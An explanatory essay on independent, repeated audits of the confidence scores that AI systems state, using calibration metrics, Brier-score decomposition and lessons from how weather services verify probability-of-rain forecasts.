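# Independent, continuing audits of the confidence that deployed AI systems state

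## What a confidence claim is and what an audit must show

AI systems that answer questions or make forecasts can attach to each output a number for the chance that it is right. Some companies sell these numbers as "calibrated", which means roughly that answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten. An audit of such a claim compares the numbers with the outcomes over many questions. It is independent if a party other than the company designs and runs it, and longitudinal if that party repeats it as new versions of the system replace old ones. Most of these AI systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. Software built on them can use a trustworthy probability to decide when to call in a person, try a stronger model or give no answer.

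### One system, 600 questions

Suppose a system answers 600 questions, gives 0.9 as the chance of being right each time, and gets 480 right. The figure of 0.9 is its *stated probability*, p. The outcome, y, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and someone has to establish it against an outside source of truth, which makes each of the 600 a *checked answer*. The *base rate* is the overall share of right answers:

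ȳ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ = 480/600 = 0.8

A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, meaning that P(y = 1 | p) = p for every value of p that it states. The system in this example is not calibrated. With a true rate of 0.9, it would get about 540 answers right, with a standard deviation of about 7, so its 480 right answers are about eight standard deviations too few if the errors are independent.

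*Overconfidence* means that stated probabilities of being right exceed the share of right answers, and *underconfidence* is the reverse. The signed gap shows which of the two is present:

G = p̄ − ȳ = 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1

A gap of zero can hide a good deal. Take a second system that states 0.9 on 300 questions and gets 240 right, then states 0.6 on another 300 and gets 210 right. Its average stated probability is 0.75 and so is its accuracy, yet it is ten points too high in one group and ten too low in the other. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) catches this. The auditor sorts answers into groups by stated probability, often ten groups of equal width, and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each group k by its size nₖ:

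ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) · |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Both systems have an ECE of 0.1. A *reliability diagram* plots each group's stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that was right on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. The first system has a single point at (0.9, 0.8), below the diagonal, and the second has that point and another above it at (0.6, 0.7).

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

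B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² = (480 × 0.1² + 120 × 0.9²)/600 = 0.17

If the system had stated 0.8 throughout, the score would have been 0.16. In general, if the true chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A score is called a *proper scoring rule* if its expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. The plain absolute difference is not proper, because stating 0.8 on all 600 questions would score 0.32, while stating 1.0 would get a better score of 0.20, so the rule would reward exaggeration. ECE is not proper either, since a system can reach zero by stating its own average accuracy every time.

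Brier scores depend on the base rate as well as on calibration, and this makes published ones easy to misread. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 language models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and compared each with a guesser who picks one of four options at random and states 25%. The guesser's expected score is 0.1875, and five models did worse. One was Claude Opus 4.1, with 0.191. But that model was right 67.3% of the time, and a forecaster with the same accuracy who stated 0.673 on every question would have scored 0.220. By that comparison the model's probabilities carried some information, and the guesser's advantage comes from a base rate of 25%. (Splitting the score into parts, the subject of a later section, deals with this properly.)

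### Three claims that sound alike

The claim "This answer is 90% likely to be right" is about a single answer, which is either right or wrong, so there is no frequency to compare with the 90%.

The claim "My 90% answers are right 90% of the time" is about a class of answers, and it predicts that about one in ten will be wrong. A user who catches a single confident mistake has therefore not refuted it. The mistake is weak evidence at most, since it is twice as probable if the true rate of correct answers is 80% as it is if the rate is 90%. Many cases are needed to settle the matter. The exception is a stated probability of exactly 1, which a single error is enough to refute. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, group those answers separately when they compute expected calibration error (ECE).

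A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single question can yield a frequency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a calibration measure for one question that compares the model's stated chance of success with its share of right answers over repeated samples. This measure still needs an outside source of truth. It also measures something different, which is how steadily the model gets that question right, and a high score on one question is no evidence of a high score on the next.

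The vendor's claim that "our probabilities are calibrated" covers every stated value and, by implication, every question anyone might ask. The claim has no definite meaning until the vendor names a population of questions, because the same system can be overconfident on one population and underconfident on another. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed the analysis in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school admission test, and all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated an average chance of 34.2%,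 while the true figure from US life tables was 9.6%.

Michael and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that stated confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder. The choice of questions can therefore produce almost any verdict. Suppose the system that got 480 of 600 questions right also answers 1,200 easier questions at 0.9 confidence and gets 1,140 right. Its accuracy over all 1,800 is exactly 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated at the only value it states, but users who ask the harder kind of question still get right answers only 80% of the time.

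### What calibrated probabilities are good for

If a system is calibrated on the questions an organisation actually asks, the organisation can predict the system's error rate by averaging the stated probabilities, without checking answers. In the example, an organisation that trusted the stated 0.9 would plan for 60 errors and get 120.

The organisation can also set rules in advance for acting on stated confidence. If a human review costs $5 and an undetected error costs $40, the expected loss from skipping review at a stated confidence of 0.9 is $4, so skipping looks right. But if only 80% of those answers are correct, the expected loss is $8, and the organisation loses on average $3 more per question than it would have spent on review.

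Calibration guarantees much less about a single case. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* shows this with an image classifier that is right half the time. A model that states 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which images to send to a human. Another that states 0.8 for one half of the images and 0.2 for the other, and is right at those rates, is just as well calibrated and far more useful, because a user who keeps only the first half gets 80% accuracy. The second model has better discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. A miscalibrated system can also discriminate well. If a model states 0.9 and 0.7 for those same halves, the ranking is still right, and a user with checked answers can find the correct cut-off. A user without checked answers who wanted 80% accuracy and believed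 the numbers would keep every image, since the stated confidences average 0.8, and get 50%.

Averages can also hide poor calibration for some users. A system that states 0.8 confidence on all 600 questions and gets 480 right is calibrated overall, even if it gets every question right in one group of 300 and only 180 right in the other. A user whose questions all come from the second group gets correct answers only 60% of the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that users may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good overall.

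### Turning a phrase into a specification

A phrase such as "confidence scores you can rely on" becomes testable once the provider (the organisation that operates the system) and the auditor (the outside party that tests it) agree on the population of questions, the event that counts as success, the tolerance, the period and the version. The specification below is for an imaginary assistant that answers questions about medicines.

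| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Questions in English about the maximum daily dose of prescription medicines sold in the United Kingdom. The auditor draws 3,000 at random from a larger pool that pharmacists wrote after the provider had fixed the version. |
| Event | The dose in the answer equals the dose in the official product information on the day of the question. Two pharmacists judge this without seeing the stated probability, and a third settles disagreements. The stated probability is the percentage that the product returns with its answer, in response to one fixed instruction. The auditor reports the share of refusals and of answers without a number, and the provider cannot pass if that share exceeds 5%. |
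| Tolerance | Average stated probability and share right differ by at most 5 percentage points in each of four bands: below 50%, 50–69%, 70–89% and 90–100%. The provider passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that limit in every band, and fails if it lies wholly outside in any band. Any other result is inconclusive. The verdict leaves out bands with fewer than 400 checked answers and names them. |
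| Period | 1 to 31 March 2027, with the questions spread evenly over the month. The verdict lapses after three months. |
| Version | One pinned version (a dated model snapshot that the provider undertakes not to change), with the product's default settings and web search on. A change to the model, the settings or the built-in instructions ends the verdict, and the auditor tests again with new questions. |

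The system with 480 right out of 600 would fail because its gap is 10 points, and the whole 95% interval, from about 7 to 13, is outside the limit.

The five-point tolerance is a choice, and it should depend on how the stated confidence will be used. For the firm that pays $5 for a review, skipping review stops being worthwhile once accuracy drops below 87.5%, so at a stated probability of 0.9 it needs a tolerance of 2.5 points. A system could pass with a five-point tolerance and still be too inaccurate for that firm to skip review.

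An audit needs a rule for scoring refusals because they are seldom random. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would make models that decline the hard questions look better than they are. In their test, the smallest GPT-5 model refused 18.7% of the time. Like the rest of the specification, the rule must be set before the first question is sent, or either side can adjust it to suit the result.

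### What independence and repetition add

A provider that tests its own system chooses the questions, the settings and whether anyone sees the result. An outside audit removes the provider's control over those choices and can test the version that customers use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) independently audited a language model that runs on users' own devices, using only the public interface. It found a confidence signal that stayed near one end of its range and did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The audit did not dispute the vendor's results for private configurations. The difficulty with a provider's own figures is that they may be accurate for a configuration that no customer can use.

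Repeating an audit matters because each result applies only to the version tested. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* limits all its conclusions to the recorded snapshots and dates, since an update can change both the answers and their calibration. In the ConfidenceBench results, the Brier score improved from 0.191 to 0.149 and then 0.103 across three releases of Claude Opus (4.1, 4.5 and 4.6). ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.141 and then fell to 0.069, though the rise is small enough to be variation between runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst of the 15 and worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. A single setting may also matter, since GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard amount.

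### Who measures calibration now

Providers publish a system card, a document on safety and performance, with each major model. Recent cards focus more on error counts than on stated probabilities. The section on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. It reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions on factual questions. An abstention rate shows that the model declines to answer some questions, but it doesn't provide a stated probability to compare with how often its answers are correct. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and the outside evaluators it engages under its compliance framework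 inform its judgments about systemic risks.

Researchers outside the companies also measure calibration, mostly as one-time measurements for a paper. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight of its models overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. On a companion text benchmark, the best calibrated of them, Claude Sonnet 5, had a gap of 10.1 points and an ECE of 0.108, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. Results for Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of expert-level questions, have included calibration error as well as accuracy. Such figures describe performance on benchmark questions, which may be very different from the questions a given customer asks.

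*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) argues that confidence needs validation and auditing before deployment, and that calibrating it once is not enough. None of these studies is a continuing, independent programme that tests each new version on fresh questions and publishes results on a schedule. ConfidenceBench has the closest design, with private questions and the same protocol for all providers, but a public leaderboard for new models is still only planned. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether such a programme exists elsewhere, perhaps under a private contract or within one industry.

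## How weather services check their probability forecasts

Weather services have long scored their stated probabilities against outcomes and published the results, a routine that AI still largely lacks. The US National Weather Service began adding a probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. Meteorologists call the scoring *verification*, and most of it needs no human judgment once the rules are set.

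### From forecast to skill score

Suppose a forecast on Monday evening gives a 30% chance of rain in Chicago on Tuesday. "Rain in Chicago" needs a definition that a computer can apply. The usual American definition is at least 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) of precipitation at a named gauge in a fixed period, such as 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. A shower that misses the gauge does not count, and neither does one at 8 p.m. This may not be quite what someone with outdoor plans cares about, but it prevents arguments afterwards about whether it rained.

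Before the period starts, the verifier archives the forecast along with the place, the time of issue and the *lead time*, the interval between the forecast and the period it covers. A revised forecast is a separate entry with a shorter lead time. After the period ends, a program matches each archived forecast with the gauge reading for the same place and hours, discards readings that fail quality checks, and records 1 for rain or 0 for none.

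A Brier score computed from these pairs means little by itself, because anyone can get a low score in a desert by forecasting no rain every day. Verifiers therefore compare it with a *climatological baseline*, the score of a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain for that place and season. The *skill score* is the proportional improvement on the baseline:

S = 1 − B/B_ref

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. If the baseline forecaster always states the base rate ȳ, and that rate holds in the sample, then B_ref = ȳ(1 − ȳ). The AI system that stated 0.9 on 600 questions and got 480 right had a Brier score of 0.17. The baseline's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the system's skill score is about −0.06.

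A poorly chosen baseline can make a forecaster appear skilled when they are not. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 50% in another. A forecaster who states 0.1 every day in the dry town and 0.5 every day in the wet one has an average Brier score of 0.17. A baseline of 0.3 for both towns scores 0.21, so the forecaster gets a skill score of 0.19 without knowing anything about any particular day. Using a separate baseline for each town removes this effect.

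Finally, the verifier breaks the results down by season, place and lead time, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total.

### The early evidence

Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score in 1950 in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He summed the squared differences between forecast and result over all possible outcomes, so for rain or no rain his score is twice the one commonly used today, which matters when comparing old scores with new ones. The paper contained a method, and evidence about forecasters came later.

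*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reported three experiments in four US forecast offices. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) drew on routine forecasts as well as experiments, and concluded that forecasters could state reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) put the skill of the National Weather Service forecasts in the 1977 paper at about 31%, averaged over all lead times. It also cites a 1992 study by Murphy and Winkler that found skill of 57%, 38% and 30% at the three shortest lead times in the cool half of the year, and 37%, 24% and 21% in the warm half.

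A 1981 review for the US Office of Naval Research, reposted in part in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), judged weather forecasters "quite well calibrated". It noted that they typically had several years' practice assessing probabilities. The forecasters also found out the next day whether they had been right.

### Common rules for national centres

Scores from different countries are comparable only if everyone uses the same events, periods and baseline. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets these in its *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System*, which it still listed as current in October 2026. The 2023 edition, updated in 2024, designates nine centres, including Beijing, Exeter, Tokyo and Washington, to run global ensemble forecasts (WMO, 2023). An ensemble is a set of model runs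 that differ slightly, for example in their starting conditions, and the share of runs that produce rain can be used as a probability of rain.

Each centre computes its own scores and sends them every month to a lead centre. The lead centre for ensemble forecasts is in Tokyo. The lead centre for forecasts from single model runs is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which says the WMO congress gave it the role in 2011. For rain, the centres tabulate how often the forecast event occurred at each stated probability, using thresholds of 1, 5, 10 and 25 mm in 24 hours. The lead centre turns these tables into skill scores and reliability diagrams, publishes them in a consistent form, keeps an archive that shows trends, and queries missing or suspect data. All centres must report changes to their models and use the climatology that the lead centres supply, so none can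 raise its skill score by choosing a weak baseline.

The system relies on a good deal of trust, and WMO did not design it to catch a centre that exaggerates. WMO recommends the tables of stated probabilities but does not require them. The mandatory scores cover the ensemble's average, its spread and the overall fit of its distribution. For most variables, each centre checks its forecasts against its own estimate of the state of the atmosphere, so an error common to both could go unnoticed. For rain, the manual recommends gauge readings but lets centres omit stations that fail a quality check. The rules are stricter for ocean waves and tropical cyclones, where centres deposit the actual forecasts and the lead centre arranges the scoring. WMO's *Forecast Verifications* gives the purpose of verification as helping users make the best use of forecasts and helping centres find improvements.

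Stable methods also allow comparisons over decades. The US Hydrometeorological Prediction Center (HPC) published annual scores, covering 1961 to 2007, for its forecasts of rainfall amounts.

### An outside audit of The Weather Channel

Weather forecasts are public, so outsiders can verify them without permission. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, collected about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the National Weather Service and the major local media. They found no clear answer as to which was best.

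A larger audit by Bickel and Kim covered the rain probabilities on the website of The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster whose cable network reached more than 87 million US households. The company did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied the ten-day forecast for one city in each of the 50 states at the same hour every day from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. They took the outcomes from hourly government records. They dropped the eight cities that had no suitable gauge within 20 km, which left 169,163 forecasts for 42 cities, with at least 15,742 for each lead time from zero to nine days. For same-day forecasts, they counted only rain that fell after they copied the forecast.

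The same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, while rain fell in 18.0% of cases. Most of the excess came from small probabilities. The website gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions, or about 270 times instead of 986. To rule out chance, Bickel and Kim calculated the range in which the observed frequency should fall 99% of the time if a stated probability f is correct and N is the number of forecasts:

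f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

For those 4,930 forecasts of a 20% chance of rain, the range is 18.5% to 21.5%. Stated probabilities from 40% to 90% passed this test, while those of 30% or less and those of 100% failed. A 20% chance of rain implies 80% confidence in a dry day, and those days were dry 94.5% of the time, so the forecasts were underconfident about dry weather.

A meteorologist at the company explained its procedures to Bickel and Kim, who then traced the fault to a computer program. The company's forecasters edited a description of the weather rather than the probabilities themselves, changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example. The program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. The cut-off for a dry forecast was 29%, and the program apparently treated all probabilities below it as nearly equivalent. Bickel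 and Kim inferred this from the procedure and the pattern of errors, and did not test the program itself.

Forecasts for more than six days ahead came almost entirely from computers and had a different fault. Eight days ahead, the website gave a probability of 60% in 4,082 of 16,815 forecasts and 50% in only 95. Nine days ahead, the observed frequency of rain stayed between 12% and 32% whatever probability the website gave. Skill fell from 36% for the same day to 0.4% at seven days and −12% at eight. These figures may slightly overstate the skill, since the baseline was a single average for all 42 cities. The difficulty of forecasting so far ahead explains the loss of skill but not the miscalibration, because a forecaster who knows little about next week can stay calibrated by stating something close to the long-run frequency.

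Same-day skill was also higher from October to March (44%) than from April to September (22.5%), when the stated probabilities were on average 8.6 points too high.

### Public and private forecasters compared

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim compared the precipitation probabilities issued by The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. They matched 12,805,373 forecasts with observations from 734 stations over two years, from November 2008 to October 2010. They used fixed rules to reject data. For instance, a day needed at least 21 hourly readings, and its reported rainfall had to be within 0.1 inch of the hourly sum. Outages and rejections removed between 5% and 6.5% of the possible pairs for each provider. The National Weather Service usually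 showed no number when the chance of rain was small, and the researchers counted each blank as 0% because they thought most users would read it that way.

CustomWeather forecast the probability of rain over 24 hours and the other providers over 12, so rain occurred in about 31% of CustomWeather's cases and 22% of the others'. A base rate nearer to 50% makes outcomes harder to predict and raises the Brier score even for an equally skilful forecaster. Bickel and colleagues therefore compared skill scores, though a provider's skill at forecasting rain over 24 hours may differ from its skill over 12.

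| Season and lead time | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day | 0.469 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| October–March, 2 days | 0.409 | 0.369 | 0.405 |
| October–March, 3 days | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.345 |
| April–September, 1 day | 0.358 | 0.330 | 0.312 |
| April–September, 2 days | 0.295 | 0.278 | 0.295 |
| April–September, 3 days | 0.223 | 0.199 | 0.255 |

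The National Weather Service beat The Weather Channel in 50 of 54 comparisons split by region, season and lead time. It had a small advantage in western states because its forecast period there began up to three hours sooner after the forecasts were collected. But three of The Weather Channel's four wins were in the West, and it lost in the Northeast, where the two services' periods matched exactly. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the company added no skill to the government's forecasts, although its 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. period was probably more useful to people in the West.

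None of the three was calibrated throughout. Of the National Weather Service's one-day probabilities for the warm season, only 10% and 90% passed the 99% test, though 20% and 30% came close. With so many forecasts, even a very small gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain is enough to fail that test. The Weather Channel had some larger errors, and when it stated 70% it rained 84% of the time. Calibration also varied by region. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) found that rain followed a stated 50% exactly half the time in California and Nevada, but 66% of the time in the Southeast. In both regions it rained less often after a stated 60% than after a stated 50%, at 46% of the time in California and Nevada and 48% in the Southeast.

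The company avoided forecasting 50% because it believed users would take the number to mean that the forecaster did not know. But where it rains about a fifth of the time, a 50% forecast means that rain is about two and a half times as likely as usual. Although Bickel and Kim had described the gap at 50% in their December 2008 paper, it was still there in the data that ran to October 2010.

### What an AI audit can copy

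Verification needs only a stated probability and an outcome, so an AI auditor can adopt much of the weather services' routine unchanged. The auditor can define success in advance, archive every answer and its probability before anyone grades the answer, reject bad data by written rules, and break the results down by subject as meteorologists do by region. The warnings about correlated outcomes also apply. WMO suggests estimating uncertainty from blocks of three days because successive days resemble each other, and ten questions about the same drug may be just as similar.

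Like those who check weather forecasts, auditors should also test the number that users see. The Weather Channel's errors at low probabilities came from an editing program, and its errors at 50% came from a company policy. A test of the underlying weather model could have missed both. An AI product may likewise round or adjust a model's probability before displaying it.

The whole routine also applies to AI systems that forecast the weather. Digital Watch's *World Meteorological Organization* describes the AI Weather Quest, a competition for AI sub-seasonal forecasts, which look some weeks ahead. ECMWF runs the competition and WMO co-sponsors it.

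The skill score is harder to transfer to systems that answer questions. Everyone who forecasts Tuesday's rain in Chicago faces the same outcome and can use the same baseline. When the event is "this answer is right", each system's base rate is its own accuracy. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.12, while another is right 95% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.045. Their skill scores are 0.25 and 0.05, so the worse system appears far more skilful. An auditor can still use the skill score to check whether one system's probabilities do better than always stating its average accuracy. To rank systems by skill, the auditor needs the same events for all of them, such as a fixed list of statements that each system rates as true or false.

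### What an AI audit has to replace

Gauges record outcomes every day at almost no cost to the verifier. Most AI answers have no such daily record, so the auditor has to write questions and pay qualified people to establish the right answers. Even the 3,000 questions planned for the medicines assistant are a small number compared with nearly 13 million weather forecasts. A random sample from a defined population can replace the daily record, but it will support only a few breakdowns, which the auditor should choose beforehand.

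Nobody knows on Monday whether it will rain on Tuesday, so a dated archive is enough to show that a forecast was made before the outcome was known. The maximum dose of a medicine, however, is already in print, and the model may have seen it in training. For such subjects the auditor needs *fresh questions*, which are written or resolved after the provider has fixed the version under test. Brooks and colleagues could also put their raw data online without harm, because the next day's weather would be new. If an AI auditor publishes questions that are still in use, the developers of the next version will have access to them, so the auditor should release only the scores until those questions are retired.

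The Weather Channel showed everyone the same forecast, so Bickel and Kim could copy it. AI systems answer privately and on request, so an auditor has to put questions to them, and the results describe what customers experience only if the questions resemble theirs. Private answers would also undermine an exchange in which providers compute their own scores. Weather centres can compute their own because other centres receive the forecasts and can check them against observations, as the WMO manual encourages them to. WMO's arrangement for waves and cyclones is a better model for AI. The provider would give every answer and probability to someone else to score.

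A weather service cannot choose which days it rains, and in an outside audit it does not choose the stations either. In an audit of an AI system, the choice of subjects can determine the result, as Michael and colleagues showed. The auditor should therefore select the questions, which requires some independence from the provider.

The other difficulty is time. Bickel and Kim collected forecasts for 14 months and published almost three years after the last one. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a study on that schedule would describe a model that had already been replaced. An AI auditor has to ask all the questions within weeks, using one fixed version of the model, and report while customers are still using that version.

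A new set of questions may be much harder than the old one, which makes it difficult to compare one version of an AI system with the next. Meteorologists seldom have this problem, since rain in Chicago, for example, is about as frequent this year as last. Auditors can make the comparison by giving every version the same secret *anchor questions*. Keeping these secret is not simple, because a provider that stores its customers' queries will have a copy after the first round.

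## Splitting a score into reliability and resolution

The Brier score of an AI system depends on how far its stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies (reliability), how well they separate right answers from wrong ones (resolution), and the base rate. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who ran the forecasting experiments with Winkler, published an identity that gives each of these its own term. An auditor needs the separate terms because a provider can correct poor reliability with a table of replacement numbers, but can correct poor resolution only with a better confidence signal.

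### Murphy's identity

Suppose the auditor groups answers by stated probability, so that all nₖ answers in group k have the same probability pₖ, and a share ȳₖ of them is right. Each right answer adds (1 − pₖ)² to the score and each wrong one adds pₖ², so the group's average is

ȳₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − ȳₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2pₖȳₖ + ȳₖ

Adding and subtracting ȳₖ² turns this into

(pₖ − ȳₖ)² + ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

The first part is the squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The second would remain even if the gap were zero, because some answers in the group are right and others wrong. The Brier score is the average over all groups, with weights wₖ = nₖ/n:

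B = Σ wₖ(pₖ − ȳₖ)² + Σ wₖȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

The last sum is the variation of outcomes within groups. It equals the total variation, ȳ(1 − ȳ), minus the variation between groups, which gives Murphy's result:

B = Σ wₖ(pₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σ wₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, *reliability*, measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. The second, *resolution*, is high when the groups differ widely in their share of right answers. The third, the *uncertainty term*, depends only on the base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the same algebra and describes resolution as the variance of the recalibrated probabilities, which result from replacing each stated value with its group's share of right answers.

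In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets reliability as the amount by which recalibration would improve the Brier score. Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated probabilities would score better than always stating the base rate.

### Two versions compared

Version A of a system states a confidence of 0.9 on 600 questions and gets 480 right, and states 0.6 on the other 400 and gets 200 right. Version B states 0.7 on all 1,000 and gets 680 right. Both have an accuracy of 0.68.

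| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.0100 | 0.02² = 0.0004 |
| Resolution | 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0216 | 0 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176 | 0.2176 |
| Brier score | 0.2060 | 0.2180 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Version B is far better calibrated and would rank first in an audit that published only ECE. But it states the same probability for every answer, so users can't use that probability to decide which answers to check. Version A's probabilities are all ten points too high, which users can correct by reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.5. This correction lowers its Brier score to 0.1960. Relabelling Version B's single probability would not separate its better answers from its worse ones.

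Suppose a review costs $5 and an undetected error costs $20, so skipping review saves money when an answer is more than 75% likely to be right. With Version A, a firm that trusts the stated confidence skips review on the 600 answers at 0.9 and reviews the rest. It loses $2,400 to errors and spends $2,000 on reviews, for a total of $4,400. With Version B, it reviews every answer and spends $5,000.

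Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found a similar contrast in practice in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They put 10,705 questions to a small open language model, nearly all of them about a passage supplied with the question. The model got about 81% right. They compared several ways of attaching a probability to each answer. One was to have the model state its confidence. Another was Laya, a separate model built to output probabilities for such judgments. A third was a "confidence head", a small classifier they trained on graded answers, which reads the model's internal state. The last column of the table gives the share of answers a user could accept without review while keeping the accepted ones 95% accurate.

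| Source of the probability | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own statement | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Confidence head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 62.1% |
| Base rate for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |

The confidence head had the worst ECE of the four but was the only one that would save much reviewing. It was underconfident, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probability to outcome, cut its ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09. The Brier score of the model's own statements stayed at 0.15 after Platt scaling. Those statements took only eight distinct values, mostly near the base rate. Laya's probabilities covered a wide range and were well calibrated across it, yet had little resolution, so an auditor cannot rule out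 a weak signal just by checking that the numbers vary. The model in this test was very small, and the head's 62.1% fell to 20.7% on six other sets of questions, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for commercial systems.

### When the base rate is the model's own accuracy

Unlike the base rate of rain, a model's accuracy can change with every new version, and the uncertainty term changes with it.

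Suppose Version C states a confidence of 0.99 on each of the same 1,000 questions and gets 880 right. Its reliability is 0.0121, its resolution is 0 and its uncertainty term is 0.1056, which gives a Brier score of 0.1177. That score is 43% lower than Version A's, entirely because Version C is more accurate. Version C is worse calibrated than A, and its stated confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

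ffrench-Constant and colleagues nevertheless read a lower Brier score as better calibration. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, the Brier score improved but ECE did not. This is what one would expect if the newer model mainly answered more questions correctly, though better resolution could also explain it. Other researchers are more careful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) treats the uncertainty term as comparable only within one model and dataset, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) leaves it out when comparing different kinds of self-assessment.

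To compare versions, an auditor should report accuracy, reliability on the same questions, and discrimination separately. Resolution is an imperfect measure of discrimination because it cannot exceed the uncertainty term. A version that is right 95% of the time has a resolution of at most 0.0475, however well its stated confidence separates its errors from its correct answers.

A better choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. Version A scores 0.67, while B and C score 0.5. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot. The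 plot is needed because AUROC doesn't measure calibration. For example, dividing every stated probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged.

Raw Brier scores are comparable across models when the event being forecast does not depend on the model. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares forecasts of prediction-market questions by averaging the difference between two models' squared errors over the markets that both forecast. Using the same markets removes the effect of differences in question difficulty. This method would not make the scores comparable if the event were whether a model's own answer is correct, because each model would still have its own outcomes.

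For question answering, a fixed list of statements to rate serves the same purpose. Michael and colleagues used 2,000 prewritten answers, half of them deliberately false. The drawback is that a model may be better or worse at judging someone else's answers than its own.

### Groups that are too wide or too narrow

Murphy's identity is exact only if every answer in a group has the same stated probability. Auditors often put everything from 0.8 to 0.9 into one group, and Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that this adds two terms:

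B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − C

V is the variance of stated probabilities within groups, and C is twice their covariance with the outcomes. If the auditor puts all of Version A's answers into a single group, with an average stated probability of 0.78, reliability is still 0.0100 but resolution drops to zero. The three usual terms then add up to 0.2276 instead of 0.2060. Adding V (0.0216) and subtracting C (0.0432) brings the total back to 0.2060.

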